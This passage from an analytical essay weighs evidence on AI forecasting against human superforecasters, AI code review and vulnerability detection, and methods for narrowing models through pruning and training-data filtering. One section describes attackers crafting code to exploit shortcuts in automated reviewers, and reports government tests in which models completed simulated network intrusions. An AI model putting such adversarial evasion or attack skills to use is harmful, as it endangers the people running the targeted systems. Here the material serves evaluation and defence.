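Good Judgment mainly objects that the human scores on ForecastBench are from 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions that July, working largely alone and rarely revising their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, and teams have done better than individuals in randomised trials. Later AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

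Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In its FutureEval tournaments, staff compare the combined predictions of ten Pro Forecasters, selected for their records, with those of the ten best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The bot team lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a loss of 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

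This answers much of the objection about old baselines, since the bots came very close to strong human forecasters who were working at the same time. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus for the claim that Pros were winning "by a large margin", which is now out of date. But the Pros still did better on 64 percent of the questions in spring, and the average scores were close because the bots won many of their questions by more. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot that season, and four did in summer.

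The most widely reported result came from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the season that ended in September 2026. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup awards points to those whose predictions stay closest to the truth for longest, so it also helps to answer every question and keep revising, which is easier for a bot because it doesn't get bored. In the spring 2026 Cup, a fairly simple bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd in a field of 1,130. It also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's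 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to "exhibition results".

Matching a crowd's median forecast, winning a tournament and having superhuman skill are three different achievements. The median is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members because their errors partly cancel, so a system that matches it is probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. It may still be less accurate than the best individual, or than a team that debates before answering. A system that wins a tournament has beaten the other entrants on one set of questions, with some help from luck. To count as superhuman, a system would have to beat the best forecasters by more than luck could explain. The summer results don't show that, though a later season's might if systems keep improving at this rate.

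### Conditional, causal and distant events

These tests cover only part of forecasting. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ones decided so far are mostly short-term and mostly from datasets. FutureEval includes other formats. In spring 2026, the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and lost by 5.02 points on 9 multiple-choice questions. There were too few questions for either result to mean much.

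People who make decisions often need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if they take a particular action. Scott Alexander described a discussion of these forecasts with Forecasting Research Institute staff in a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute was working on a better test.

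Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the question someone cares about. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer might be yes even if their victory does no harm, because a bad economy could help them win and then continue. A forecaster can get this right from the correlation alone. Predicting the victory's effects requires comparing worlds that differ only in who wins, and nobody can check the answer because only one of those worlds will exist.

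One way around this is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare the ones that differ only in the election. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a person but not for a program. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he doesn't know of any studies of how well it works. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure this kind of skill. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the change caused.

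This gap matters for premise 4 because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies a causal model only for systems that make good decisions after every kind of change, and the benchmarks don't test for that. A system could top all of them using many correlations, with a poor understanding of what causes what.

Forecasts over decades are even harder to assess, because researchers would have to wait for the outcomes. They can't simply test a model on questions about past events, because its training data may include what happened, and telling it to ignore that information works badly.

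### What produces the accuracy

The leading systems are general language models run inside what developers call a scaffold, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that leads a model through a long research process. Cassi's scaffold, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

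Metaculus runs its own, simpler bots with a summary of the news and a short prompt. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots, built on OpenAI's o1, won the bot tournament in early 2025, but by spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten.

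*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' own analyses and other research, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander later estimated about six months. So scaffolds help, but general models soon reach the same level without them.

Search is essential. The same review reports that removing it from AIA Forecaster in a live test made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. The full system scored 0.1002 on a live set of 64 market questions. If that was the same test, the version without search scored about 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. Part of the loss may have come from losing the ability to look up market prices. ForecastBench's runs, which had no access to news, also scored barely above 50 on the Brier Index when the market price was missing.

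A superforecaster who hadn't seen a newspaper for a year would do badly too, so these systems' reliance on news doesn't show that they are only good at looking things up. Metaculus's own bots allow a more useful comparison, because they get the same news but use different models. In spring 2026 the bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.2 points against the others, and 8.9 in a setting that let the model reason at greater length. GPT-5.2 improved from 6.5 to 8.6 with its high-reasoning setting. The margins of error overlap, so these gains are only suggestive, but they can't have come from better news. Over the first four tournaments, the choice of model affected a bot's score most. Newer models tend to have both broader knowledge and better reasoning, so that result doesn't show which of the two helped.

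Some of the accuracy comes instead from recalibrating forecasts with a simple formula, like the last step in the example about the government. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is most of the 0.020 by which GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters in 2025, although the questions were different. In an earlier study by Phan and colleagues, which used questions that had already been decided, a language model scored 0.0999 and a human crowd 0.0952. Recalibration improved the model's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts. Better calibration also let the hypothetical translator beat a careless expert without knowing the hard facts.

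*Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes most of AI's advantage to speed. Its author had expected poor judgement to hold AI back, but came to believe that people often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

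Those examples support the first half of premise 4. A program can't retrieve the right facts about Ethiopia and the Pope's travels unless it can read about both and recognise what matters. Counting past cases also takes broad knowledge, since someone has to decide which governments resemble the one in question. Fast retrieval on an open range of subjects therefore can't fully replace broad knowledge, because it partly depends on it.

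It is less clear how much breadth a system needs. Foresight-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Lightning Rod trained on past questions and their outcomes, scored 0.179 on a set of Metaculus questions, while a general model about seven times its size scored 0.211 (lower scores are better). Training for the task evidently made up for a large difference in size, as it did for some translation models. But specialised models like this still start from general ones, and according to Metaculus, none had matched the best general models of its time.

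There is less evidence for reusable reasoning, partly because base rates work so well on most questions. They work badly on AI progress, which Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during the year. Alexander counts this among their failures, though events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, and repeated errors in the same direction may come from one big mistake about AI. He also reports the view that people who reasoned from general principles, such as how models improve with scale, predicted AI progress better than people who started from history. If so, the best human forecasters lacked something these questions required, and a machine could match them without it.

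## Code review and security: the effect of hostile inputs

A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and either approves it or points out what is wrong. An AI service that does this has a narrow interface, taking in code and returning a verdict, but the code may run a hospital's records, a web browser or a tractor. Some of the faults that reviewers look for are vulnerabilities, which let an attacker read private data or take over a computer, for example. Code review differs from most translation and forecasting because some people gain when the reviewer makes a mistake, and they may be able to choose the code it reviews.

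Even code written without malice can be hard to judge. Suppose a company sells two programs, a wiki where employees may read every page and a payroll program where they may see only their own salaries. Both use the same permission check, which lets users open any record that belongs to their employer. The check is right for the wiki, but in the payroll program it lets employees read their coworkers' salaries. The check's code doesn't show which program it belongs to.

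### How attackers remove shortcuts

An automatic reviewer could approve any code that checks permission before opening a record and reject any code that doesn't. This is a shortcut, because it relies on a feature that correct code usually has. The reviewer will score well if most faulty submissions come from programmers who forgot the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut misjudges 1 percent of ordinary submissions and a human expert misjudges 3 percent. The shortcut is better. But an attacker looks for code on which the shortcut gives the wrong verdict, so it misjudges all the attackers' submissions, while the expert misjudges 30 percent of them. If attackers send a share $a$ of all submissions, the two error rates are

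$$\text{shortcut: } 0.01(1-a)+a \qquad\qquad \text{expert: } 0.03(1-a)+0.3a$$

The expert does better when $a$ is above about 2.8 percent. Cases that were rare in ordinary work have become common, so the score now reflects worst-case performance more and average-case performance less. The average also understates the problem, because the attackers' submissions are the most likely to do damage.

The developer can patch the shortcut by requiring the check to compare the person's employer with the employer on the record. The patched shortcut catches some careless checks but still approves the payroll flaw. Another rule could require payroll code to compare the person with the employee on the record, but it would reject correct code that lets managers see their own team's salaries. The developer would then need exceptions for managers and auditors.

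Each patch to the reviewer's rules leaves a smaller gap, but an attacker needs only one gap. After enough rounds, the rules have to cover what each piece of code does and who should be able to see which data. A reviewer that could work out both and compare them wouldn't need a new rule for every case, so repeated attacks favour a reviewer that models what the code does and what it is for.

But repeated attacks don't reliably produce such a reviewer. The Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of training against earlier ones.

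### What no reviewer can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a mathematical limit on how well any reviewer can do. It covers properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, such as printing the word "hello" at some point, no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether each one has the property.

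Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will print "hello". Any program can be turned into a new one that runs the original with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when the original stops, so a perfect "hello" detector would also detect which programs stop.

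People can't decide all these questions either. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and print "hello" if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever print anything, because that depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742.

Rice's theorem rules out a reviewer that always answers, accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A reviewer can still avoid ever accepting an unsafe program if it rejects some safe ones. Even a reviewer with plenty of general cognition would fail on some programs, so the theorem doesn't show that a reviewer needs it.

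### High scores without the right information

For years, researchers trained programs to detect vulnerabilities and reported high scores. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that in 88 percent of 81 papers from leading venues, the task was to read one function and decide whether it was vulnerable. A function is a named block of code that other parts of a program can run.

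Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 were, and in every case the fault depended on something outside the function. One function, for example, splits data into pieces and crashes if another part of the program sets the number of pieces to zero. A reviewer has to examine the code that uses the function to tell whether this could happen. For 82 of 90 supposedly secure functions, the researchers could also describe a plausible program in which the function would be vulnerable. As with the permission check, whether these functions are secure depends on code outside them.

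Detectors could have scored well on some datasets without the information they needed by relying on word counts. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program that received only the number of times each word appeared in the code. On the BigVul dataset, its F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found, and a perfect score is 1. On a different dataset, the program scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector, so word counts didn't work everywhere. The experiment also doesn't prove that published detectors relied on them.

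Better data was enough to expose a code model's weakness at detecting vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with more accurate labels, no duplicates, and test code more recent than the training code. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68 percent on BigVul, an earlier dataset, and 3 percent on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score to only 18 percent.

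Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. As in Winograd schemas, the two texts are nearly identical but have opposite answers, so a shortcut based on what they share must get one wrong. GPT-4 judged both functions correctly in 13 percent of pairs, even when it wrote out its reasoning first. Random guessing did so in 23 percent.

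Newer models still do badly on this test. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave seven models pairs of functions from six collections, showing them one function at a time. The results below are for four of the models on the largest collection, which has 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both right | Called both vulnerable | Called both safe | Both wrong |
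|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |

Random guessing would put 25 percent of pairs in each column, so Grok only matches chance in the first column, but guessing would also get both versions wrong in 25 percent of pairs. When Opus gave the two versions different verdicts, both were correct about 90 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The larger models can evidently detect some flaws, but they usually give both versions the same verdict because most of the text is the same.

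The low scores are also partly due to a flaw in the test. Most functions could be dangerous in some program, so a cautious reviewer who can't see the rest of the program may reasonably flag the repaired version too.

Specialised training didn't solve the problem in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test. They scored each model by subtracting its share of completely wrong pairs from its share of completely right ones. Grok 4.3 scored 22 points, while seven smaller models tuned for security scored between −3 and 4. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for specialisation. Six general models raised false alarms on 10 to 50 percent of safe functions, compared with 9.7 percent for a specialised model that runs on one graphics processor. A low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many real flaws a model finds, but specialised agents were also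 better at finding flaws in web applications while they were running. Dahiya and colleagues attribute this more to the testing method they built into the agents than to the size of the models.

### Finding flaws in whole programs

Tests on entire programs give a system the context that single functions lack. The largest so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges based on real open-source software. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones, to avoid using flaws that might have been in language models' training data.

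To prove that it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. This requirement ruled out the shortcuts that worked on labelled functions, because a system can't find such an input by counting words. However, the test can reveal only flaws that cause visible misbehaviour. It would miss the flaw in the payroll program, which would show people each other's salaries without crashing.

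According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent), taking 45 minutes per repair on average. Each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

All seven systems combined general language models with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see which ones break it. Fuzzing needs no information about what the program is for. Language models helped by writing promising inputs or suggesting where to search. The team from the security company Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were enough once experts had divided the work into well-defined steps. It came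 second. A good division of labour can evidently replace some of the reasoning that a single reviewer would need.

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built to search for unknown vulnerabilities. Google's *A summer of security* dates Big Sleep's first real-world discovery to November 2024. In summer 2025, with help from threat intelligence, it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Cloud said that only attackers knew of the flaw and that they were about to use it. According to Techzine, years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed it. Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checks the result before Google reports it.

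By 2026 this kind of search had become routine for the Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two consecutive versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. It doesn't report how many of these bugs AI found, but one that AI did find had been in the code for more than 13 years. The system can use several general models, and Google gives it Chrome's entire history of changes and known flaws. Developers also write files explaining which parts of the browser should trust which others, and a "critic" agent reads them. These files provide a statement of what the code is for, which the permission check lacks.

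Evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measure how well models attack systems, a skill related to code review but distinct from it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which involve breaking into a test system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures of 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview.

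AISI also simulates attacks on company networks. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

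An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it, while a reviewer mainly needs to find it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but not that it was much better at finding them. Companies reported many more serious vulnerabilities after its release, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. The ability to exploit flaws still helps a reviewer, because a working demonstration distinguishes a real flaw from code that only looks suspicious.

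On whole programs, the leading systems are general models that use specialised tools, but it is less clear that they need to be so general. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it.

None of these tests shows that AI review is superhuman, because they don't compare it with the best human reviewers on the same code. The closest evidence is Mozilla's opinion, reported by Epoch AI, that Mythos Preview is as good as elite security researchers. The tests also don't show how well the systems resist deliberate deception, because most of the flaws were accidents or imitations of past flaws.

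### Narrow checkers that attackers can't fool

Some very simple programs resist every hostile input within their scope. One example is the type checker, which programmers use every day. A type is a label for a kind of data, such as "number" or "date", and a type checker rejects any program that uses data of the wrong kind.

A type checker could prevent the crash that happens when a function splits data into zero pieces:

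1. The programmer defines a type called "non-zero number".
2. The only way to create a value of this type is through a function that tests whether a number is zero and refuses to continue if it is.
3. The splitting function accepts only non-zero numbers.
4. The checker rejects any program that gives it an ordinary number.

If the language allows no way around these rules and the checker works properly, no programmer, however clever or dishonest, can write a program that requests zero pieces and passes the check. The checker compares labels and needs no information about what the data means.

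Static analysis examines a program without running it. Some static analysers are sound, meaning they never miss a fault of the kind they check for. One method is to track the range of values each variable could have. If $x$ and $y$ are both between 1 and 5, then $x+y$ is between 2 and 10, so dividing by $x+y$ is safe. But $x-y$ is between −4 and 4, which includes zero, so the analyser raises an alarm if the program divides by $x-y$. The alarm is false if the program always makes $x$ larger than $y$. Sound analysis is possible despite Rice's theorem because it allows false alarms like this one.

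Formal proof can establish much more detailed properties. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of C code. A program checked every step using only the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A general language model could write the proof, and the checker would still need no general cognition.

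These checkers are a serious counterexample to the claim that a reviewer needs general cognition to handle hostile inputs. They do better against attackers than people or any general model. But their guarantees cover only what someone has specified. The seL4 proof, for instance, assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the C code into instructions for the processor, worked correctly, so it gave no protection against flaws in either.

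### When to restrict the code

Narrow checkers work best for rules that are the same in every program, such as not dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. The Chrome team is gradually converting its code so that the compiler can enforce such rules. According to Google, 97 percent of the browser's own code now compiles without warnings under a strict check for unsafe memory use. The team is also using Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, to rewrite parts with a history of flaws. Both changes make hostile inputs less dangerous without requiring a reviewer to understand browsers.

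A formal proof could establish that the payroll program lets people open any record belonging to their employer, and the program would still be wrong. To catch this flaw in the permission check, someone has to specify that employees may see only their own salaries, with exceptions for managers and auditors. Writing that specification takes knowledge of payroll and of what the customers want. Once people have written it precisely, a narrow checker can enforce it against every attacker, but an attacker can still look for cases where it differs from what its writers intended.

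Most software has no complete specification, and its purpose keeps changing. The Chrome team warns that a small change in one place can turn safe code elsewhere into a serious vulnerability. It uses language models to look for these interactions because traditional static analysis misses them. The team's files explaining which parts of the browser to trust are written in ordinary prose, so the reviewer has to interpret them.

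Hostile inputs increase the need for general cognition when the right verdict depends on a purpose that nobody has stated precisely and the reviewer has to accept code in whatever form programmers write it. If people can state the rule exactly and refuse any code that a checker can't verify, hostile inputs are instead a reason to narrow the specification. Programmers then have to rewrite safe programs until the checker accepts them, which is worthwhile for the core of an operating system but perhaps not for a wiki.

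Translators can rarely refuse a text for being hard to interpret. There are exceptions, such as aircraft maintenance manuals in Simplified Technical English, which limits writers to approved words, most of them with a single meaning. A service that accepted only such manuals would have far fewer ambiguities to resolve, but its inputs would no longer come from an open domain, so the argument's first premise wouldn't apply.

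## Whether broad cognition can be kept out of a narrow system

Even if the best translators and code reviewers today are general models, developers might be able to build equally good narrow ones. People who doubt this often confuse the claim that a network must train on broad material to learn certain narrow skills with the claim that the finished system must keep that breadth. A network might need broad training to learn a skill and then lose most of what else it learned without getting worse at the task, much as people can still read after forgetting the books they learned from.

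### A skill that needed broader training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested the claim about training with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the control digits at the start determine which of the other digits count. The network should output the parity of those digits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise. It has to learn from examples with correct answers which digits each control digit refers to.

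A small version has two control digits and four others. The first control digit refers to the first two of the others, and the second control digit refers to the last two. If the four digits are 1011, the answers are:

| Control digits | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. Its answer is 1 exactly when the answer to one of the two simple tasks is 1 and the other is 0, so a network that can already do both simple tasks only has to combine their answers.

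The main experiment used four control digits and 64 others, with each control digit referring to four of the 64. A simple task therefore depended on 4 of the 64 digits, and there are 635,376 possible sets of that size. The composite task depended on 16, for which there are about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ possible sets. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing, because the missing digit reverses the answer half the time.

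Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the composite task in equal proportions. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically in under 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The successful networks were trained on far fewer examples of the composite task, since it made up only a fifth of their training.

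This is probably because the network's first layer works out the four simple answers and its second layer combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks have similarly strong effects. Narrow training works in many domains. Self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text, and the superhuman game and weather programs were each trained on a single domain.

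The simple tasks that added breadth were also all components of the composite task. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network may need practice at the parts of a skill, but not that it needs to learn unrelated subjects. A service that translates only leases probably needs to handle grammar, money and the behaviour of landlords, but not protein chemistry. If the service accepts any text, the parts come from nearly every subject.

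### Cutting down a general network

A developer who already has a general network can try to make it narrower by pruning or distillation. Pruning deletes the parts of the network, often single neurons, that matter least for a chosen task. The pruned network keeps any other abilities that the remaining parts support. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs on the chosen task only. If the smaller model starts from scratch, it learns only what it can pick up from those outputs.

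Pruning a skill out of a network is harder when it shares neurons with other skills. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore that family's composite task with brief retraining. Often they could also partly restore the other family's composite task, so the two skills were entangled, though how much varied a lot between networks. Pruning worked better after further training with a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons. In the example they describe in detail, the unwanted skill then disappeared and retraining didn't bring it back.

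They also tried to make a small language model that specialised in predicting Python code by pruning Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it briefly on Python. For comparison, they distilled new models from the larger Llama-3.1-8B and trained others from scratch. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning gave substantially better predictions than either alternative. The pruned model started with an advantage because it kept much of what it had learned in its original training, so the result mainly helps developers who already have a general model.

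Once the network was retrained, deleting random parts of it had worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python, so the model's skill at Python apparently isn't concentrated in a separate group of neurons. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so the smaller models may not have been much narrower.

*SCALPEL* (2026) describes the opposite operation, removing one ability at a time from a version of Llama-3.2-1B. Across 24 language tasks, the method reduced performance on all but one of its targets and had a much smaller effect on other abilities. Abilities that involve generating a lot of text, presumably including translation, were harder to isolate. *SCALPEL* attributes this to their reliance on broad, shared parts of the network.

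Separation might be easier in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each word piece through only a few of them. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports the effect of deleting experts that ranked highly for one subject but not for the others.

| Experts deleted | Mathematics score | Science score | Code score |
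|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each deletion mostly affected the subject it targeted. The small changes in other subjects may be noise, especially in mathematics, where the test has only 30 problems. But without its specialised science experts, the model still scored 59 percent on a science test where guessing would give 25 percent. Most of its ability in science must come from parts it also uses for other subjects.

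*PreMoE* (2025) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Different subjects shared only 4 to 16 percent of their two most important experts, but 80 to 86 percent of their top 128. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), the specialisation lies in particular neurons within and across experts, so deleting whole experts may be too crude. *EMO* (2026) proposes training for separation from the start by making all the words in a document use the same small pool of experts, so that each pool can specialise in a subject and eventually work without the other experts.

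### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer can prevent a network from acquiring knowledge instead of removing it after training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless.

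They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chosen so that the wording of the options didn't give away the answer, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones about 34, where guessing would score 25. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, or on tests of reading and common sense. One of those tests covered how everyday objects behave, which is the kind of knowledge needed to work out that a toy box can fit in a playpen.

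The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million word pieces of the kind of text they had removed. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail after a few hundred steps of such retraining. But all these models were weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got about half of the original hazard questions right. A stronger model might infer more of the missing biology from the text that remained.

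Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They removed individual word pieces instead of whole documents, so an article on biology could lose a sentence about treatment and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or the humanities. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

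A developer who relies on filtering has to train a separate model for every combination of subjects it wants to offer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a small removable module for each sensitive subject to a shared core. When the network trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the core only sometimes does. Switching the module off later removes most of the network's ability in virology. In a test with four removable subjects, this method nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. It also gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

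The core always stays on. An earlier design without one did badly because each module had to learn the basic structure of language from limited data. This partly supports the claim that specialised skills need broader training, though the broader training here is in ordinary language. Roland and colleagues also warn that if an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

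What a network learns from other subjects can improve its performance on one it was never trained on. Roland and colleagues trained a network on children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines. It still predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered network that was 65 percent of the way through training. They suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language structure, while larger models gain more from facts specific to the subject. This would explain why filtering becomes more effective as models get larger.

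These filters remove a few subjects from a broad system, but the narrow system in the argument about translators would have to keep one ability and lose nearly everything else. That may be impossible for a translation service, because its users may submit texts on any subject. If its developers filtered out medicine, for example, the service would probably mistranslate medical texts. Developers can still remove hazardous virology and accept worse translations of virology papers, but each subject they remove narrows the range of texts the service can translate well. A service for mathematics or code could lose more subjects without getting worse at its task.

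### Small models for mathematics and code

VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, has 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/450 as many as DeepSeek-R1. By Weibo's figures, it scored 74 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, compared with 70 for DeepSeek-R1. But on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, it scored 47 percent, compared with 72 for DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model announced in December 2024, had a similar imbalance. It scored 80 percent on a set of contest mathematics problems, compared with 75 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On short questions about obscure facts, however, it got 3 percent right, compared with 39 for GPT-4o, partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline to answer when unsure.

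Facts seem to take up more of a model's capacity than mathematical methods do, because a method for solving equations works on many problems, while a fact like a minor painter's birthplace is useful for only one question. The small models could therefore lose much of their factual knowledge and still do well at mathematics.

They didn't begin as narrow networks, however. Weibo built VibeThinker on a mathematics model from Alibaba, itself adapted from a general language model, and Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on ordinary web pages. Michaud and colleagues observe that most specialised models are general ones with extra training, and that the best systems for mathematics and code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. This fits the idea that broad training helps a network acquire a skill, and that the finished system can then do without much of the breadth. But developers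 could also be starting from general models because adapting one is much less work than training a new model from scratch.

### Knowledge kept outside the model

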